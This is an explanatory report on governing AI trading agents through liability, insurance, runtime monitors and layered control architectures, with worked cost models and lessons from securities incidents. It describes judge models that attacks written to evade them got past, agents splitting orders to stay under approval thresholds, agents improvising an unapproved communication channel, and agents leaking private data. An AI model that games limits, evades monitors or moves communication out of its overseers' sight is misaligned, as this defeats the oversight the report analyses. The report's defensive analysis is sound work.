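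Strict liability also spares the victim from having to prove what reasonable care is for a new technology, when most of the evidence is in the other company's logs. But it can discourage companies, especially small ones, from deploying useful agents, and it gives victims less reason to protect themselves. A supplier that fills an absurd order without questioning it should perhaps bear some of the loss. Strict liability seems the better rule for harm to outsiders who had no chance to negotiate terms or inspect the agent, with damages reduced if the victim was careless. Companies that deal with each other regularly can divide the risk by contract.

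### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable, regardless of fault, for some harms caused by defective products. It counts software and AI as products. Member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products that go on the market from that date.

According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive into national law by late summer. Twelve other member states had drafted legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

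Any victim of a faulty agent would have to prove the fault, and the directive makes this easier. A court can order a manufacturer to present its evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make this presumption easier to obtain. States can also decide whether a manufacturer escapes liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale.

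Companies that buy servers will gain little directly from the EU's product liability directive. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss of data not used professionally. A technician injured by a defective control program could claim, but a company whose agent paid too much could not. An online platform can be liable if it acts like a manufacturer or another business in the supply chain. National contract law still applies alongside the directive.

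### Insurance and principals who cannot pay

Holding a company liable achieves little if it has no money to pay. In Quoine's case, the trades left two traders owing bitcoin they did not have. B2C2 argued that Quoine stood between buyer and seller in every trade and so carried the risk that a trader could not pay, but the court disagreed.

A marketplace can take on that role by buying from the supplier and selling to the buyer, so that each company depends only on the marketplace. It would then need deposits or a reserve fund to cover members who default, and members would pay for this through higher fees. Escrow is simpler for a single purchase, but it covers only the price. If faulty servers destroy $200,000 worth of equipment, the $18,500 in escrow would cover less than a tenth of the loss.

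Insurance can cover larger losses. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and technology policies against the new directive. A buyer should also ask whether its policy covers losses from a bad deal made by an agent that followed its instructions, since an insurer may regard them as ordinary business losses.

Agents are harder to insure if many run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000 in a year. The expected total is $100,000. If the failures are independent, the total will rarely exceed $200,000. But if one faulty model update causes them all, there is a 1% chance of losing $10 million at once. The insurer needs far more capital in the second case and will charge for it.

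Insurers can also encourage care by requiring spending limits and reliable logs, and by making the insured company pay the first part of each loss. A marketplace could require members to carry insurance, although this would burden small suppliers most.

### The $10,000 overspend

These rules can be applied to the company that lowered its limit from $20,000 to $10,000 while its agent was negotiating. Suppose the agent then bought servers for $20,000.

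The two agents probably made a binding contract, at least in the US, because the company had put its agent on the marketplace with the power to buy and the supplier could not see the new limit. The company probably can't escape the contract under the law of mistake, because it was wrong about its own budget, not about the price or the goods. The result could have been different if the company had told the supplier about the new limit. A sales agent that then rushed to close the deal could not reasonably have relied on the old one.

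A chargeback would probably fail too. The servers match the quote, and if the company had signed a payment mandate for $20,000 and not revoked it, the records would show a valid payment. The company's best hope is a cancellation window or an agreement with the supplier.

The company loses less than $10,000 because it also has servers it didn't plan to buy. If it can sell them for $7,500, it loses $2,500. If the supplier takes them back for a 15% fee, the company loses $1,500.

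The company could try to recover that amount from the vendor of its purchasing agent. It would have a good claim if the vendor had promised that the agent would check the limit before every order. If the manual stated that the agent checks only at the start, the company should have stopped the agent when changing the limit. Even a good claim may bring in little, since software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer has paid.

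## How the layers substitute for and weaken one another

Checking the current limit before each order would have spared the company that loss. In other cases, a check costs more than the harm it prevents, so it is cheaper to pay for the harm afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares safety regulation, which tells people beforehand what they must do, with liability, which makes them pay afterwards. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for all of it, whether that party might escape a claim, and what each system costs to run.

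On the marketplace, the operator's protocol and monitors work like safety regulation, and claims for damages work like liability. A company sets its own spending limit voluntarily because it would otherwise bear the loss, so liability can also lead to prevention.

### Shavell's tests applied to agents

The party that understands a risk best should usually decide how to reduce it. A supplier knows how reliable its stock records are and what it would cost to improve them. If it must pay for every wrong delivery, it can choose between better software and more frequent counts. An operator that prescribed one of these would be guessing. But individual traders know little about risks that arise from many deals together, such as 500 purchasing agents switching suppliers at once. The operator is better placed to set a rule for those risks because it sees all the orders. The case for liability is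 also somewhat weaker when agents run on language models, because a company that deploys one may be unable to predict its mistakes.

Liability is a weaker deterrent when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a supplier with $3,000 in assets can spend $500 on a check that removes a 5% chance of losing a buyer's $18,500 payment. The check prevents an average loss of $925, so it is worth buying. But the supplier can lose at most $3,000, so its own expected loss is only $150 and it will skip the check. The marketplace could require the check, or require a deposit large enough that the supplier could lose more than $10,000. Agents make this problem worse, because a faulty one can close ten such deals before anyone notices.

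A company may also escape a claim because nobody can identify it, or because each victim loses too little to complain. If a supplier overcharges 400 buyers by $50 each, it gains $20,000, but no buyer will spend $100 on a claim to recover $50. A single rule or monitor on the marketplace can cover all 400 orders.

Liability is often cheaper to administer, since nobody needs a court until harm occurs, whereas safety rules add a cost to every transaction. Software narrows this gap by automating the checks. In a test by Tallam, a policy engine took about 5 to 15 microseconds per decision on average, while a dispute over one delivery can take people hours. But human review and wrongly blocked deals still cost money.

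The tests favour different tools for different harms. Liability suits a dispute over missing memory between two established companies, because the supplier can pay and the buyer knows whom to sue. It does little for a buyer who pays an unknown seller abroad, so that buyer needs protection before paying. Shavell's working-paper version of *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) similarly argues for direct constraints on activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators know too little and some injurers escape payment, so using both is generally better.

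### What each layer saves

How much one layer is worth depends on the others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a marketplace carries 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful and would each cost a buyer $500. Prevention removes 60 of the harmful messages. A monitor catches 80% of the remaining 40, so eight get through. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless messages, and each of these 198 false alarms costs $5. For each harmful message that gets through, the buyer recovers half the loss but spends $100 on the claim, for a net cost of $350.

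If prevention removes a share a of n harmful messages and detection catches a share d of the rest, the total cost is

C = n(1 − a)(1 − d)[(1 − r)L + c] + Fk,

where L is the loss per message, r the share recovered, c the cost of a claim, F the number of false alarms and k the cost of each. With all three layers, C is 8 × $350 + $990 = $3,790, before the cost of prevention.

| Layers in use | Harmful messages that get through | Cost |
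|---|---|---|
| Recovery only | 100 | $35,000 |
| Prevention and recovery | 40 | $14,000 |
| Detection and recovery | 20 | $7,990 |
| All three | 8 | $3,790 |
| All three, but detection catches only 40% | 24 | $9,390 |

Prevention saves $21,000 if the marketplace has no detection but only $4,200 if it does. The two layers are partial substitutes, so a marketplace with a good monitor should pay less for extra prevention.

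Prevention can cost more in lost business than the $4,200 it saves. Tallam cites CaMeL, a defence that limits how data can flow through an agent. On a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, agents completed 77% with CaMeL and 84% without it. If the 10,000 messages make up 500 negotiations, and prevention reduces the share of negotiations that end in a deal by the same seven percentage points, the marketplace loses 35 deals. The loss exceeds the saving if each deal is worth more than $120 to the companies.

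Recovery mostly moves a loss from one company to another. The $2,000 the buyers recover comes from the suppliers, so the total cost to both sides is still $5,790. Recovery reduces that total only if the prospect of paying makes suppliers more careful, which depends on their chance of being caught and the size of the penalty.

Recovery can also make buyers less careful. A $400 check that prevents one $500 loss is worth buying. But if the buyer expects to recover half the loss, the same harm costs it only $250, so it saves money by skipping the check.

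### Shared blind spots

The last row of the table describes a monitor that tends to miss the same messages as prevention. It catches only 16 of the 40 harmful messages that prevention leaves, and the cost rises from $3,790 to $9,390. This weakness could go unnoticed if the monitor is tested alone, because it scores 76% if it catches all 60 messages that prevention would have removed and 16 of the others. Prevention then adds no protection, since 24 harmful messages get through with or without it.

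Different judges' mistakes can overlap strongly. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) tested language models as judges of whether an agent's proposed tool call fits its task. In the Chinese-language test, Qwen3.5-9B missed 16 of 457 malicious calls and GPT-4o-mini missed 32. If their mistakes had been independent, about one call would have got past both judges. The results for the two judges in sequence imply that 11 did. In the English version, independent mistakes would have let about one call past both, and the results imply that ten got through.

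Different companies developed these two models, so buying from two vendors is not enough to make the models' mistakes independent. Reid and colleagues warn that agents from different organisations are likely to use the same few commercial models anyway. A company can't find out which model its counterparty uses unless the marketplace requires disclosure.

It is safer to combine checks that work in different ways. Ordinary code can compare an order with the spending limit, and a live inventory feed can contradict a sales agent's claim about stock. Neither check depends on a language model noticing that a message looks suspicious. Companies should also test a monitor on messages that have already passed the prevention layer.

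### When strict rules push deals elsewhere

A strict marketplace can lose deals to places with no rules. Suppose 1% of its deals go wrong and tighter rules would cut this to 0.2%, but 5% of deals go wrong elsewhere. If the tighter rules drive more than about 17% of its deals elsewhere, more deals will go wrong in total than before.

Companies may switch off controls that make their agents less useful. In tests by Xia and colleagues, agents completed about half as many runs with a mediator as with a monitor. Few companies would keep a mediator like that if a competitor's agents worked without one.

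A counterparty can also lure an agent away with a link, but there is little evidence that strict rules make agents leave. OpenAI's agents improvised a message board before the Hugging Face intrusion, which shows that agents can create an unapproved channel but not that trading rules would lead them to do so.

The marketplace operator can give companies a reason to stay by making its rules easy to follow and offering services they can't get elsewhere. If it provides escrow and dispute resolution only for deals made on the marketplace, a buyer who follows the supplier's link and makes the deal elsewhere loses that protection.

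### Side effects of formats, thresholds, liability and logs

Structured messages help all three layers. If an order has separate fields for quantity, price and quote, the purchasing agent cannot leave one out, a monitor can check each field, and an investigator can find the disputed term. Reid and colleagues add that a fixed format gives engineers a natural place to attach logs and tests. If better formats halved the false alarms in the invented case and reduced the cost of a claim from $100 to $40, the marketplace would save $975 even if it caught no more harmful messages.

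Agents that know a threshold have a reason to stay just below it, for example by placing four $4,600 orders under a $5,000 approval limit. Keeping the limit secret makes this harder, but it also makes decisions harder to appeal. The marketplace could instead publish the limit and review a random 20% of smaller orders. A reviewer would then have a 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, chance of seeing at least one of the four orders. An agent could also avoid a limit on refunds by granting credits. Tallam therefore ties approval to the power to give away money, whatever the tool is called.

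Heavy liability can lead to excessive blocking. In Ge's Chinese-language test, Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.0% of malicious calls but blocked 37.5% of harmless ones, while GPT-4o-mini caught 93.0% and blocked 3.2%. If the same rates applied to the 10,000 messages without prevention, Llama would let through two harmful messages and block about 3,700 harmless ones, while GPT-4o-mini would let through seven and block about 320. Llama's five extra catches would prevent $2,500 in harm, but its extra false alarms would cost about $17,000 at $5 each.

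An operator that pays for every harmful message but not for blocked deals would still choose Llama. Compensation for wrongful blocks would correct this incentive. A negligence rule could also help, because an operator that used a reasonable monitor would not have to pay for the few harmful messages the monitor missed.

Logs make attribution easier, but secrets such as the spending limit can also leak from them. Reid and colleagues also report that agents often reveal private information when they justify a decision, even if their instructions forbid it. An agent that must explain every refusal could therefore expose its limit to the supplier.

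Some cryptographic methods let an agent prove a claim, such as that its company has enough money for an order, without revealing the data behind it. But hiding the data gives an investigator less to examine. A proof that an order was within the limit would not reveal that the manager had typed $20,000 instead of $10,000. Private logs linked by exchanged hashes avoid this problem because the full record still exists if there is a dispute.

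### Three layered architectures from 2026

Ge's Layered Governance Architecture combines a sandbox that isolates the agent's code, a judge model that checks each tool call, short-lived permissions for communication between agents, and a log that software can add to but not change. In Ge's test, the full system blocked 48 of 50 malicious calls (96%) and 8 of 50 harmless ones (16%). The median delay was about 980 milliseconds, nearly all of it from the judge.

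The judge was responsible for every block, so the test does not show that the other layers stop anything the judge misses. It does show that they add little delay, about 18 milliseconds. The other layers may well be needed, because the judges caught only 50% to 63% of 30 calls that Ge wrote to evade them. Ge argues that the sandbox and permissions would stop harmful plug-ins that the judge misses, but the full-system test included no such plug-ins.

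In Tallam's five-plane architecture, a central component makes one decision about each step, and four other systems carry it out by controlling the network, identities, devices and data. Besides allowing or denying a step, the central component can also reduce an agent's permissions, change a request, ask a person or reverse an earlier action.

Tallam built the decision software and simulated the rest. The software calculated the agent's authority correctly for all 5,000 random chains of delegation. In a test of the log, linked hashes exposed only 88.2% of deletions, because no later entry refers to the last one. Regularly recording the newest hash separately raised the detection rate to 100%.

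The claim that the full architecture would stop seven kinds of attack rests mainly on worked examples. The architecture requires access to the agent's software at seven points, and few current systems let an outside program inspect a plan before the agent acts on it. An attacker who took over the central component would control every decision.

Fernandez calls a different four-layer model "irreducible", arguing that no three of its layers can provide all four guarantees. One layer makes each decision and carries it out in a single step, so nothing can change in between. The others enforce limits based on an agent's history, monitor its behaviour over time, and divide capacity among the agents' owners.

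In 160 simulated trials, removing the history, monitoring or allocation layer always broke at least one guarantee, but without the single-step layer the relevant guarantee still held in 95% of trials. The main argument for that layer is therefore that an attacker could exploit a gap between a check and the action. Fernandez reports no delays.

In the model, the layers also affect one another. If the allocation layer gives an agent too much capacity, the agent may take unusual actions, and the monitor may report a change in behaviour although the agent has not changed. If the agent gets half its fair share, the monitor needs twice as long to detect a real change, because it sees fewer actions. Layers can also help each other. When enforcement tightened in response to the monitor's results, agents' measured deviation from expected behaviour settled at 0.128, compared with 0.419 without this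 feedback.

| Architecture | Measured effect and delay | Argued but not measured | Difficulty between organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge | Blocked 96% of malicious and 16% of harmless calls; 980 ms | Other layers stop what the judge misses | The judge needs the agent's task, which may be confidential |
| Tallam | Correct limits on delegated authority; 5–15 microseconds for the decision alone | A complete system stops seven kinds of attack | No method for joining logs and no decision-maker that all companies accept |
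| Fernandez | All four guarantees held in simulation; no delay reported | The single-step layer is necessary | The system must know who owns each agent |

All three architectures mainly combine prevention and detection. Their logs could support a later claim, but none of the tests includes a refund, fine or damages, so the tests provide little evidence on how the post-hoc layer changes the value of prevention and detection.

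### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Securities markets have more experience with combining all three layers. *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers lessons from these markets and proposes automated containment alongside liability and insurance.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a large trader had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. This increased the volume,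 so the program sold faster.

An automatic halt helped to stop the fall: the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused the futures for five seconds, and their price then began to recover. Many individual shares had no comparable halt, and some traded for a cent. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash, but a sale at 55% below the earlier price stood.

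The prospect of cancellation can make a crisis worse. Suppose a trader buys falling shares on one exchange and sells them on another. If only the purchase is later cancelled, the trader still owes the shares and may have to buy them at a much higher price. Regulators reported that uncertainty about cancellations can make traders less willing to trade. Attribution was also slow. In 2015, US authorities charged the trader Navinder Sarao with market manipulation, including on the day of the crash, but his contribution to the crash remains disputed.

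After the crash, exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares. The SEC also required brokers with direct market access to check orders before sending them and reject any that appear to be mistakes or exceed preset credit or capital limits. Customers can't bypass these checks to reach an exchange faster.

Such checks were inadequate at Knight Capital, a large US broker, on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The update accidentally activated an old function on the eighth, which kept sending orders because it did not register that earlier ones had gone through. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

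Knight had several chances to avoid or limit the loss. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped orders when the account exceeded it. During the incident, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the old function there too.

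The market's other layers did little for Knight. The exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 affected stocks, because most prices had moved too little to justify cancellation. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million, a small sum beside its $460 million trading loss. Even the threat of that loss had not made the firm careful enough, because nobody there had recognised the danger. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have contained the loss without anyone understanding the fault.

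A purchasing agent could similarly fail by repeating an order whose confirmation it did not register. The buyer should therefore connect its running total to the software that signs orders. If the total appears only on a manager's screen, the agent can keep buying until the manager looks.

### Where the comparison with securities fails

Shares in the same company are interchangeable, so an exchange can compare each trade with recent prices. But an order for ten servers with installation and a three-year warranty may have no comparable recent sale. A marketplace that automatically cancelled sales at unusual prices would also cancel some honest discounts.

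Stock orders use fixed fields, so one trader's software cannot persuade another's to ignore a limit. US stock trades also settle a day after they are made, which leaves some time for corrections, whereas nobody can undo the disclosure of a confidential network plan.

Securities markets also have institutions that agents lack. Every order on a US stock exchange comes through a broker that is responsible for it, and regulators can require exchanges to halt trading at the same time. Reid and colleagues find no comparable arrangement for agent platforms. If one marketplace paused its agents, they could continue on another. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business to stop a wider failure.

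Public thresholds work better for a whole stock market than for a single buyer, because a purchasing agent can easily keep its own orders below a $5,000 threshold, but a single trader can rarely keep a whole index from crossing one. US exchanges announce in advance that a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index will normally pause trading for 15 minutes, and this happened four times in March 2020.

### The mix for each governance tier

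The best mix depends on whether one organisation controls every agent, several share a framework, or none has common authority.

| Tier | Prevention | Runtime detection | Post-hoc consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | Company-wide permissions and spending limits | Checks on all agents, using methods with different weaknesses | Investigation and repair |
| Federated governance | Shared protocol, signed orders and escrow | Private limits checked by each company; shared records and market patterns by the operator | Deposits, disputes, sanctions and liability |
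| Open environments | Few permissions, small purchases and no advance payment | Each company's own checks; every counterparty treated as untrusted | Claims only against parties the company can identify |

Inside one company, a damages claim would only move money between departments. The company can change its agents directly, so it should rely mainly on prevention and detection and use investigations to improve both. Shared blind spots are a particular danger because the company may use the same model throughout. Ordinary code should enforce the budget even if a language model also reviews each purchase.

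A marketplace for companies needs all three layers, but not equally for every member. An established supplier with assets and insurance can face lighter checks, because buyers can identify it and recover their losses. A newcomer may need to use escrow or pay a deposit. The operator should apply rules on shared resources to every member, since a company that restrains its own agents can lose out to competitors that don't. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language-model agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource, although they could have used it sustainably.

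On the open web, the buyer has to rely mainly on prevention. An agent can cheat and return under another identity, so the buyer may recover nothing. Suppose the monitor in the invented case also catches only 40% of what prevention misses, because the buyer knows so little about its counterparties. If prevention still removes 60 of the 100 harmful messages, the cost is $12,990. Prevention would have to remove 90 to bring the cost down to $3,990, close to the original $3,790. To remove that many, the buyer would probably have to refuse most unknown sellers, including many honest ones. That may be acceptable when the buyer needs a $20 cable, but it has good reason to use the marketplace for an $18,500 server order.
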